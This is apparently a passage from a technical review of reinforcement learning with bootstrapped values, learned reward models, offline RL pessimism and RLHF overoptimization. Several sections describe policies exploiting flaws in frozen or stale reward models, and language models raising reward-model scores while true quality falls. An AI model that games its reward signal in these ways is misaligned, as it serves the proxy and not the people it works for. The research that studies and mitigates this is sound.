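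If each bootstrapped target adds a bias of 0.01 and nothing is discounted, the one-step version accumulates a bias of about 41 over 4,096 steps. The 64-step version accumulates only 0.64, because it bootstraps 64 times over the same distance. Park and colleagues found that longer targets of this kind also substantially improved results on the robot tasks. Thrun and Schwartz had similarly recommended in 1993 that targets include more observed rewards and fewer estimates.

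When the data come from another policy, longer targets can give a good action too low a value if poor actions followed it. Abraham and colleagues point out that a 64-step target includes the rewards of the next 63 recorded actions, even if the current policy would have chosen better ones. On the longest maze tasks in their benchmark, results got worse as they lengthened the targets.

Their alternative keeps the one-step target and uses the longer recordings only as a check. For the optimal policy, the value of an action can't be lower than what one expects from taking it, following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally:

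Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ E[rewards from step i to step j − 1, discounted, + γ^(j−i) maxₐ Q*(sⱼ, a)]

If a value estimate is below its lower bound, a penalty pushes it up. A matching penalty pushes a later estimate down when it implies a better result than acting optimally from the earlier state could give. Estimates that satisfy both conditions receive no penalty, so a recording of poor actions does no harm. The method beat both one-step and longer targets across the benchmarks tested, with a similar running time.

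This approach is also biased. The inequality holds on average, but training checks it against one recording at a time. In an environment with random outcomes, a lucky recording can push an estimate up, while an unlucky one leaves it unchanged. This resembles the original problem with the maximum, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that random environments introduce bias.

Lowering γ would shorten the horizon more directly, but *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules this out for long tasks with rare rewards, because the distant reward would then hardly count. The paper also describes a problem with the policy itself. When a policy is given a distant goal as input, the next action contains little information about which goal it serves, and training tends to fit irrelevant details of the state instead of the goal. Some failures on long tasks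 may therefore persist even when the value estimates are accurate.

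## Learned rewards that change while the value model trains

In the experiments on overestimation, the reward formula stayed the same throughout training. But if the reward model is still learning, the value model has to predict a sum of scores that keep changing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model, a value model and a policy together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and much of the later work on simulated robots builds on their design.

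### Training three networks at once

Their algorithm runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, the current reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy and the value model from those scores.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip or declares a tie.
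3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its latest version goes back to the first process.

No process waits for the others, so the scores can change at any point in the policy's training.

People judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward, although it tended to be less stable. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Atari games were harder, and training with 5,500 comparisons matched training on the true reward in some games but fell well short in others.

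Several details of the design deal with the changing reward. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these work better when the reward changes. One of them, trust region policy optimization, limits how far each update can move the policy, so a policy that has settled on one behaviour may explore too little to find behaviour that a new reward model scores highly. They therefore gave the policy a small bonus for acting randomly. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to a constant spread and gradually slowed the collection of comparisons. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from an untrained policy, and the rate of collection halved after two million steps. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new behaviour would have enough influence on it.

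### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. They used about as many comparisons (5,000 instead of 5,500 on Atari), but the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained policy rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that winning points is good. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the reward model had never learned to score.

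More comparisons from later in training don't always solve the problem. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the reward model from their best run on each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. These reward models had learned from comparisons collected throughout the run. The new policy didn't do significantly better in any game than policies trained in the usual way, with a reward model that kept changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

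The original policies could exploit the same kinds of flaws, but only briefly. When a policy started to collect high scores for bad play, the bad play appeared in the next clips and new comparisons lowered its score. Ibarz and colleagues saw such temporary drops in performance during joint training, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes. They saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. Updating the reward model therefore protects the policy, but it also makes the value model harder to train.

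### Old scores in stored experience

The difficulty is greatest for algorithms such as DQN that store past experience and train on it many times. Each stored step normally includes the reward the policy received at the time. If a reward model computed that reward, the stored number becomes out of date when the reward model changes.

The value model then learns from a mixture of versions. Let r̂₁, r̂₂ and so on be the successive reward models, and let wₖ(s, a) be the share of the stored copies of a step that carry version k's score. Training to minimize the squared error leads to the values that would be correct for the average reward

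r̄(s, a) = w₁(s, a) r̂₁(s, a) + w₂(s, a) r̂₂(s, a) + …

No version of the reward model produced these scores. If r̄ differs from the current reward model by at most ε, the resulting value error is at most ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as for any other reward error.

Suppose a robot can either crawl or walk, and keeps doing whichever it starts. The first reward model gives crawling 0.8 per step. After new comparisons, the second gives crawling 0.2 and walking 0.6. The replay buffer holds 90,000 crawling steps with the old reward and 10,000 with the new one, so the stored rewards for crawling average 0.74. At γ = 0.99, crawling appears to be worth 74 and walking 60, although crawling is worth only 20 under the current reward model. If the robot keeps crawling and the buffer discards nothing, the average falls to 0.6 after another 35,000 steps.

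Old stored scores can also make a constant shift in the reward harmful, even in a continuing task. Christiano and colleagues in effect made their tasks continuing by removing the signals that end an episode. But if the reward model's zero point moves and the stored scores stay the same, the shift applies only to recent steps. Behaviour then looks better or worse depending on when it was recorded.

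### Recomputing the stored rewards

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) recomputed the reward of every stored step each time they updated the reward model. This takes little work compared with gathering new experience, because it only requires running the reward model over the stored steps, with no new behaviour or human judgements. In the example above, all 100,000 crawling steps would immediately have a reward of 0.2.

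PEBBLE combines this relabelling with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Before anyone compares clips, the policy explores for 10,000 steps, rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This makes the first clips more varied and easier to judge. Relabelling later replaces the stored exploration rewards with learned ones, so the early experience is also useful for the real task.

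On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This ablation covered only that task, with ten runs of each version. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method that used PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. That difference can't be credited to relabelling alone, because PEBBLE also had the exploration phase and chose its clips differently.

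Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared PEBBLE and the PPO method more fairly in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, by giving both the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing clips. They explain that soft actor-critic, which PEBBLE uses, is efficient because it reuses past experience, but that this reuse also makes it vulnerable to a changing reward. PPO copes better because it trains on recent behaviour and then discards it. Even so, PEBBLE beat the PPO method on most of the benchmark's tasks, with large gains in robotic manipulation. Once relabelling had updated the old scores, the benefit of reusing data seems to have outweighed PPO's robustness. Both methods often did poorly when some of the comparisons were wrong, a problem that relabelling can't fix.

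Ibarz and colleagues had already avoided outdated rewards in 2018 in a slightly different way. They stored steps without rewards and used the current reward model to compute a reward whenever training used a step. Relabelling is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a traffic controller that learns from a language model's comparisons and relabels all its stored steps whenever the reward model changes.

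Relabelling works because the program can run the reward model again on old data. If the environment itself changes, as when a robot's joint wears out, nobody can recompute what an old action would lead to now. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adjusts how often training draws each stored step when the rewards or the environment's behaviour change. On four simulated robot tasks, this improved performance by 11.54% over the best earlier methods for choosing stored steps. With a learned reward, recomputing the old rewards is more direct than drawing outdated steps less often.

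### Old rewards inside the value model

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the value model's predictions still reflect the old ones. Suppose the robot's value model had learned that crawling is worth 80, which is correct for a reward of 0.8 at γ = 0.99. After relabelling, the bootstrapped target is

0.2 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.4

The correct value is now 20, but the first training target is only 0.6 below the old estimate. With a separate table entry for each state, each full pass over the data removes 1% of the remaining gap. Walking is worth 60, so crawling would still look better for about 40 passes. If the reward model changes again before then, the correct value changes before the value model has reached it.

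Algorithms that discard old experience have a milder form of this problem. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.97. With a steady reward and no end to the episode, the share of the estimated return that comes from newly scored steps is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) = 0.005/0.03485 ≈ 14%

The value model supplies the other 86%, and its predictions may partly reflect earlier reward models. The resulting errors are unlikely to cancel, because a new reward model usually changes some scores more than others. Setting λ = 1 would remove this source of bias but add noise. Changing the reward model more slowly would also help, because the value model would have more time to adjust, but the policy could then exploit each flaw in the reward model for longer.

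### Training a new policy on the finished reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) expanded the frozen-reward test of Ibarz and colleagues into a dedicated study. They trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, and trained a new policy on it from random starting weights. They then measured both policies with the true reward, which they knew because a program rather than a person had made the comparisons.

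Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds. The original policy trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the run, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, and then five new policies on each reward model.

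More training raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies. So the setting that looked best by the usual measure, the original policy's return, produced the reward models that were worst for training new policies. Outdated rewards in the replay buffer are an unlikely cause, because McKinney and colleagues relabelled the stored steps, as in PEBBLE. The new policies also learned from a fixed reward, so their lower returns did not come from the reward changing while they trained.

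McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips are the cause. With 8 million steps, the original policy became good early in the sequence of comparisons, so nearly all the clips showed fast running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from poor to good. A reward model trained mostly on fast running may learn fine distinctions between good runs but give poor guidance to a robot that can't run yet. The clips they examined fit this explanation, but they did not test it, for example by adding clips of poor behaviour to the 8-million-step runs.

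The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid with a single goal. Longer training of the original policy moved the learned reward further from the true one, by a standard measure of distance, but did not harm the new policies. McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial failures are unlikely in such a simple task, because the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the current reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

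### A five-member ensemble in a small gridworld

The failure is easier to see in another of their experiments, which used a 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates the inside half from the outside half, and the policy earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so there were few clips of the outside half to constrain the reward model there. In some runs, the reward model scored an outside cell higher than any inside cell.

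With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, the new policy did at least as well as the original in all 20 runs. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual test would not have shown the benefit of the ensemble.

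Averaging helps because the five networks rarely make the same mistake about an outside cell. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation of the error by √5, or about 2.2. A new policy tends to find the cell with the largest positive error, as the maximum does in Q-learning. Double Q-learning or TD3 would not help here because the overestimate is in the reward itself.

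In this experiment, McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly from the learned reward, without training a value model, so errors in value learning can't explain the bad policies. In HalfCheetah, they trained a separate value model with each new policy, which makes reward errors and value errors harder to separate. They also used a single reward network there, so the ensemble result doesn't show whether averaging would have helped.

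### A reward model and policy that fit only each other

These results suggest that a policy can behave well even if a new policy could not learn the same behaviour from the final reward model. The original policy learned from a sequence of reward models. Early versions may have moved it from falling over to running, so the last version only had to keep it running well. A new policy has to learn everything from the last version, which may score the policy's early behaviour almost at random. The limit of 3,000 comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs could have made this worse, because by the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons the reward model no longer trained on the earliest ones.

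The original policy's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate in general. *B-Pref* includes graphs in which PEBBLE's learned reward follows the true reward closely over time. Those graphs use behaviour from a policy that PEBBLE had trained, so they show agreement only on the kind of behaviour that policy produces.

This failure matters little to someone who wants one policy for the environment in which it trained, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method learns a policy and not really a reward. The failure matters more to someone who later wants to use the reward model with a larger network or a stronger algorithm, or who reads it as a record of what people want. Developers of language models face a related problem when they retrain reward models on new answers.

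The same failure occurs when the reward model learns from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. In *EvIL* (2024), new policies trained on the final learned reward earned a negative return on the four-legged Ant robot and stopped improving too early on three other robots. Retraining worked significantly better when the reward learning used an ensemble of reward models and reset the policy during training. Resets plausibly help because they make the reward model score the behaviour of barely trained policies again.

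*EvIL* reports a similar result for value models. Using the critic from the expert's training as an extra guide for new policies slowed learning on three of the four robots and helped only on Ant. The researchers suggest that beginner and expert policies visit different states, and that the size of this difference varies between robots. If so, a value model can become as closely tied to one policy as a reward model can.

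### Keeping poor behaviour in the comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) repeats McKinney and colleagues' test on a method that starts from a human-written reward formula. The formula may be badly flawed, and a network learns a correction to add to it. In every round, people compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. When the formula ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the score of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one.

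New policies trained on the repaired reward were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic policy. The method may have avoided the earlier failure because the formula gives some guidance even where there are no comparisons, and because the reference policy keeps other kinds of behaviour in the data. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, which suggests that the range of behaviour the policy covers matters more than how well it performs. However, when the starting formula was a random network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance in a small gridworld.

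Training the new policy for much longer improved it in the pandemic task but made it worse in the glucose task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimization.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, add examples of poor behaviour with less effort. They record 50,000 steps of a random policy, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and use these steps both to pre-train the reward model and to fill the value model's store of training data. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong and bias both models, but they found the bias to be small because random behaviour earns little reward. Across four algorithms and nine tasks,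 the method significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly hurt it. The policies were trained alongside the reward model, so these results don't show whether the finished reward model could train a new policy.

### Checking new experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method meant to stop harmful changes before they reach either the reward model or the value model. The environment supplies rewards, some of them faulty, and the reward model learns to predict them. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains one with the new step in its data and the other without it. It then scores both resulting policies with the current reward and value models, and stores the new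 step only if including it doesn't lower the score.

Each score adds up n predicted rewards and then uses the value model for everything after them. If no predicted reward is off by more than ε_R and no value by more than ε_Q, and the simulated steps are accurate, the score is off by at most

ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

At γ = 0.99, that is about 9.6ε_R + 0.90ε_Q for n = 10, and 63ε_R + 0.37ε_Q for n = 100. Looking further ahead makes the check depend less on the value model and more on the reward model. Because the program compares two scores, it can accept a step that makes the policy worse by up to twice this error.

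In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the checked learners performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. The method has to start from experience that contains no exploitation. Random behaviour was enough for the robots, but for the gridworlds this experience had to come from a version with the fault removed. Most of the experiments also scored policies using the environment's true dynamics, which a real robot would not have.

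The check can also preserve existing errors in the models. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, a new step with a low reward could steer the policy away from it. But the current models would score that change as a loss, so the program would discard the evidence that could have corrected them.

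## Learning from fixed data, where no new experience corrects either model

In most of the systems described so far, the policy kept acting while the models learned, so an overrated action eventually produced a disappointing result. A hospital can't let a program try out drug doses, so the program has to learn from records of past treatment, an approach called offline or batch reinforcement learning. If the reward model is also trained on a fixed set of human judgements, neither it nor the value model gets new evidence against its mistakes.

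### Values for actions nobody tried

The bootstrapped target for a recorded step is r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The data include s′ but may not include any example of a′ being taken in it, so the Q-network may have to extrapolate the value from cases that look similar. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

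Suppose every patient in state s′ received treatment A, which is worth 10, and the network has learned this value correctly. No patient in s′ received treatment B, which is worth 0, but the network estimates its value at 15. The policy therefore selects B. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the training target for the previous step becomes 14.85 instead of 9.9. Because the data contain no example of B in s′, no training step directly corrects the estimate of 15.

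More data of the same kind reduces the random noise that causes overestimation in Q-learning, but it does not help here because the action is still missing. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested how serious this problem was in practice, using data from a single policy. Standard algorithms performed poorly, and even existing algorithms designed for fixed data failed to beat the policy that had produced the data.

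### Staying near the data, or lowering the estimates

In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) divide most remedies into two families. One keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Batch-constrained Q-learning, from the 2018 paper, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the records, and the policy considers only these. However, a policy confined this way to mediocre data may never become good.

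The other family lets the policy consider any action but lowers the estimates of unfamiliar ones, which is a form of pessimism. The best-known example is *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It adds two terms to the usual squared error, one that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and one that pushes up the values of recorded actions. In a simplified form, with y as the bootstrapped target, the loss is

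α(E_policy[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Let π(a|s) be the policy's probability of action a, and μ(a|s) the share of recordings in state s that took it. With a separate table entry for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

An action that the policy chooses more often than the data do gets a lower value, and an action that it chooses less often gets a higher one. Suppose 90% of the recordings in a state took action A and 10% took action B, while the policy chooses each half the time. Then B's value falls by 4α and A's rises by 0.44α. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is too low by 1.78α. In general, this shortfall is

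α Σₐ (π(a|s) − μ(a|s))²/μ(a|s)

The sum is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the policy matches the data and rises to 7.1 in the example if the policy chooses B 90% of the time. The shortfalls also accumulate, because each target contains the next state's estimate. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 1.78α in every state adds up to 178α.

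The method thus guarantees a lower bound on the policy's average value but not on the value of every action, since A's estimate went up. The formula also fails for an action with no recordings, where μ is zero and nothing in the loss stops the value from falling. In a neural network, the values of similar recorded actions partly limit this fall.

Pessimism of this kind can hurt performance when most of the data are poor, because the penalty then favours poor actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour on two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random behaviour grew. This result fits the explanation, although having fewer expert examples might hurt other methods too.

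Zhang and colleagues use disagreement between two critics instead of counting how often an action appears. Their lower bound for an action is

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − k · |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

and their method shifts the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises this bound before using it in a target. They set k = 1 in all their tests, which makes the bound equal to the smaller of the two estimates, the same quantity that TD3 uses. Both critics learn from the same records, however, so they may agree on a wrong value for an action that neither has seen.

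### When new experience finally arrives

A policy trained on fixed data often gets worse before it improves once it can act again. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) recorded data with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time and enlarged the dataset until it was sufficient for learning an optimal policy. Ordinary online training still quickly undid what the policy trained on this data had learned, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation for the decline.

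A common explanation for the drop in performance at the start of online training is that the policy reaches situations that the data covered poorly, where the critic's errors worsen it before new experience corrects them. de Lara and Shkurti propose that a region of poor policies also separates the offline and online solutions. To test this, they measured the performance of networks on the straight line between the parameters before and after online training. In the tasks where performance had dropped at the start of online training, it also dipped along the line. As they acknowledge, training doesn't follow a straight line, so this result supports their explanation without proving it.

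One method trains the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action to match an estimate of the direction in which actions become more common in successful recordings. Away from the data, Q-values then rise towards familiar actions instead of all being pushed down. In all six tasks tested, policies trained this way moved to online training without an initial drop in performance.

### A reward error and a value error on one action

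All of this assumes that the recorded rewards are correct. When a reward model supplies them, an action may be rare or absent in the records that train the value model, and it may also be missing from the comparisons that trained the reward model. The comparisons usually cover far less behaviour than the records, so the reward model may have to score many recorded steps unlike anything people judged.

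Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and an unfamiliar one is worth 8. The reward model overrates the unfamiliar action by 2.5, and the value model overrates what follows it by another 2.5 after discounting. The estimate is 13, so the policy picks the worse action. Correcting either error alone lowers the estimate to 10.5, which is still above the familiar action's 10. The policy chooses correctly only after a penalty is applied for each error. Like the maximum in Q-learning, the policy's choice also favours actions for which both errors are positive.

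Disagreement among critics may not reveal the reward error. If ten critics learn from the same reward model, all ten learn that the action earns 2.5 more than it does, and they can agree perfectly. Disagreement among reward models, on the other hand, contains no information about how the value model extrapolates. Adding a separate penalty for each kind of disagreement covers both errors, but it can make the policy too cautious when the errors would have cancelled.

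### A guarantee for rewards inferred from human choices

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that one penalty can cover both errors in a setting where the data are a person's recorded actions instead of comparisons. They assume that the person picks better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q is the person's own estimate of future reward. Their algorithm has three steps:

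1. Find the Q-values that best explain the recorded choices.
2. Subtract the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value, and fit a reward function to what remains.
3. Work backwards from the last step of the task, computing values from the fitted reward and subtracting a penalty Γ(s, a) from each.

The first step needs an extra assumption, because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state would not change the choices. Li and colleagues assume that one known action has a Q-value of 0 in every state.

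The penalty must be at least as large as the combined error in the reward and in the predicted value of the next state. When every state–action pair has its own table entry, their penalty comes to

Γ(s, a) = b/√(N(s, a) + 1)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the data and b is a constant. A pair that appears 99 times gets a penalty of b/10, and a pair that never appears gets b. The general version does the same for combinations of features, so that similar situations can share evidence.

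The reason this works is short. Because the penalty is at least as large as the error, the pessimistic estimate for the chosen policy is never above its true value. For the best policy, the estimate is too low by at most twice the penalties along its path. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate, so

V(best policy) − V(chosen policy) ≤ 2 · E_best[Γ(s₁, a₁) + Γ(s₂, a₂) + …]

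The right-hand side contains only penalties that the best policy would incur, so the data need to cover that policy's behaviour well but can leave out any amount of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues call this single-policy coverage. This condition is much weaker than requiring data on every action in every situation, but nobody can check it directly without knowing the best policy.

For n recorded trajectories of H steps each, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. This is about the same rate as when the rewards are observed, but having to infer them multiplies the loss by a factor that grows like e^H. Each additional step multiplies that factor by about 2.7, and offsetting this takes about 7.4 times as much data. Such a factor is plausible because, under the assumed choice model, a person takes an action worth H less than another only e^(−H) times as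 often, so the data contain little evidence about the worse action. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the factor.

### OPRIDE and a lower discount where values disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, reduce the influence of uncertain estimates by changing the discount factor. They start with recordings that have no rewards and ask for only ten comparisons. Several reward models learn from the answers, and each trains its own value function, so differences between the value functions reflect uncertainty about both the reward and the values. The program uses these differences twice. It first looks for the pair of recordings whose difference in value the value functions dispute most, and asks for a comparison of that pair. In the final training, it sets the discount factor to

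- 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each batch with the highest variance across the Q-values
- 0.99 for all other steps.

If the next state's estimated value is 50, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces its contribution to the target from 49.5 to 35. An error in the immediate reward still enters the target in full, but errors from later steps count for less. If the lower factor applied at every step, a steady reward error of 0.1 could cause a value error of at most about 0.33, compared with 10 at γ = 0.99.

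The rule is pessimistic only when values are positive. A next state worth −50 would contribute −35 instead of −49.5, which makes the action look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining rewards between 0 and 1. But the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so anyone using this rule with such a model needs to set the reward scale first.

The OPRIDE ablation tests the discount rule separately from the choice of questions. The scores are for simulated robot-arm tasks, and higher is better. The first column shows Preference Transformer, the earlier method that OPRIDE builds on. The second uses Provable Data Sharing, which penalizes uncertain rewards instead of changing the discount.

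| Task | Preference Transformer | Reward penalty, random questions | Discount rule, random questions | Full OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| Button press | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet closing | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
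| Sweeping | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 78.5 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 | 83.5 |

With random questions, the discount rule averages about 12 points more than either alternative. Choosing better questions adds another 25, so most of OPRIDE's advantage comes from collecting better evidence, not from pessimism. Another table in the paper mixes these two effects when it compares penalizing the discount with penalizing the reward. Its reward-penalty scores are identical to those for random questions above, while its discount-penalty scores use OPRIDE's chosen questions, so the much larger benefit it seems to show for penalizing the discount includes the benefit of better questions.

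The settings matter too. On bin picking, the score was 93.3 with a lower discount factor of 0.7, 72.1 with 0.5, and 70.9 with 0.95, though some of these results varied widely between runs. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers a version of the question selection but not the discount rule.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies on deliberately wrong rewards, following earlier work that found offline learning can succeed with them. On a pushing task, a policy trained with zero reward at every step scored 57.5, against 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a soccer task, a policy trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, against 45.4. OPRIDE did far better on other tasks, such as sweeping, where the best wrong reward led to a score of 29.0. A method that stays near good data can perform well even with wrong rewards, so here too a good policy is weak evidence of an accurate reward model.

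### Agents trained inside a learned world model

Some offline methods also train a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and use it as a simulation in which to train the policy. The policy can then try actions that are missing from the records, but the reward model has to score simulated behaviour and the value model has to learn from it, so the errors of all three models can combine.

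Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a separate penalty for each kind of uncertainty that enters the simulation:

r̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a)

Here r̂ is the average prediction of several reward models, u_R is the largest disagreement among them, and u_T is the largest disagreement among the world models. The two λ settings control the amount of caution. The bound on the policy's loss likewise has two terms. One shrinks with the number of recorded steps and the other with the number of comparisons, so even a huge number of recorded steps can't make up for too few comparisons. Each term also depends on how well its data cover the best policy, which can be a very demanding requirement when the comparisons are between whole recordings.

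They reduce it by asking people to compare simulated behaviour from policies that might be optimal. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their method needed about 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best possible score of 100, while choosing the most uncertain pairs of real recordings took about 642. In a small test problem, performance fell when they removed the penalty on the world model from the final policy's training. They did not report the same test for the reward penalty.

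Value estimates can still be wrong when the world model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned world model with the true dynamics. This should have been the ideal case for methods that penalize errors in the simulation, but they all failed completely on most of the environments tested.

Simulated episodes are usually short, which can cause value errors even when the world model is right. The episodes start from recorded states and stop after a few steps, and the value model estimates the return from there. Some states can be reached only at the last step, so their values are used in the targets but never trained. If the value model overrates one of these states, the policy learns to head for it. This is extrapolation error again, but it comes from states whose values were never trained instead of actions that were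 never tried. A penalty on the world model can't remove it, because the world model isn't wrong. The value estimates themselves need to be pessimistic, and a learned reward would need to be as well.

### Penalizing unsupported answers in language models

A language model in RLHF can always write new answers, so its value model has plenty of fresh experience. But the comparisons used to train the reward model are usually fixed, and the new answers may look less and less like the ones in them. This can cause overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the offline idea to this problem by changing the value model.

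The first step is to recognize unfamiliar answers. For this, the reward model is trained to predict the next token in its own comparison data as well as to score answers, which adds almost no computation. Let μ(a|s) be the predicted probability of token a after the text s. In theory, a token is supported if μ(a|s) is above zero, and an answer is supported if all its tokens are. In practice, the threshold is 0.0001.

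Whether an answer was supported turned out to be a useful signal of the reward model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues took answers the policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with an answer from the initial model. They then checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. In one run, the two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Two more runs gave similar results.

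Their algorithm, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), then changes the target for the Q-value:

- if μ(a|s) > 0, the target is the usual r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′)]
- otherwise, the target is Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest value possible, where r_min is the lowest reward.

Suppose that at one point in an answer, the policy chooses a supported token 80% of the time and an unsupported one 20% of the time, and the reward model would score the finished answers 2 and 6, respectively. With γ = 1, the ordinary value is 2.8, so the unsupported token has an advantage of +3.2 and training makes it more likely. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues instead used −15 for unsupported choices. This lowers the value to −1.4 and gives the unsupported token an advantage of −13.6 and the supported one +3.4. Once the policy no longer chooses the unsupported token, the value is 2, as it would be without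 the penalty.

This last property is the core of their guarantee. They prove that repeated updates with the new target converge to a single set of Q-values, which are never higher than the ordinary ones. If a policy uses only supported tokens, supported tokens keep their ordinary Q-values. An idealized version of the algorithm therefore improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. Conservative Q-learning, by contrast, also changes the values of recorded actions. However, the guarantee concerns the reward model's score, and it assumes that the values are exact and that the supported tokens are known exactly.

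In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against reward models of three sizes and measured true quality with the gold model. The reward model's score rose with every method. The gold score eventually fell under most of the alternatives to BSPO, which included ordinary PPO, a penalty for drifting from the initial model, and ensembles of four reward models. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising and ended highest. BSPO also kept the number of unsupported tokens low, and it let the language model move further from the initial model before quality suffered than the drift penalty did.

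They repeated part of the comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. BSPO's answers beat the initial model's 57.5% of the time after 79 training steps and 61.5% after 158. Over the same steps, the figure fell from 50.8% to 46.8% for PPO, and from 53.2% to 51.8% when using the lowest score from an ensemble. Neither experiment used human judges.

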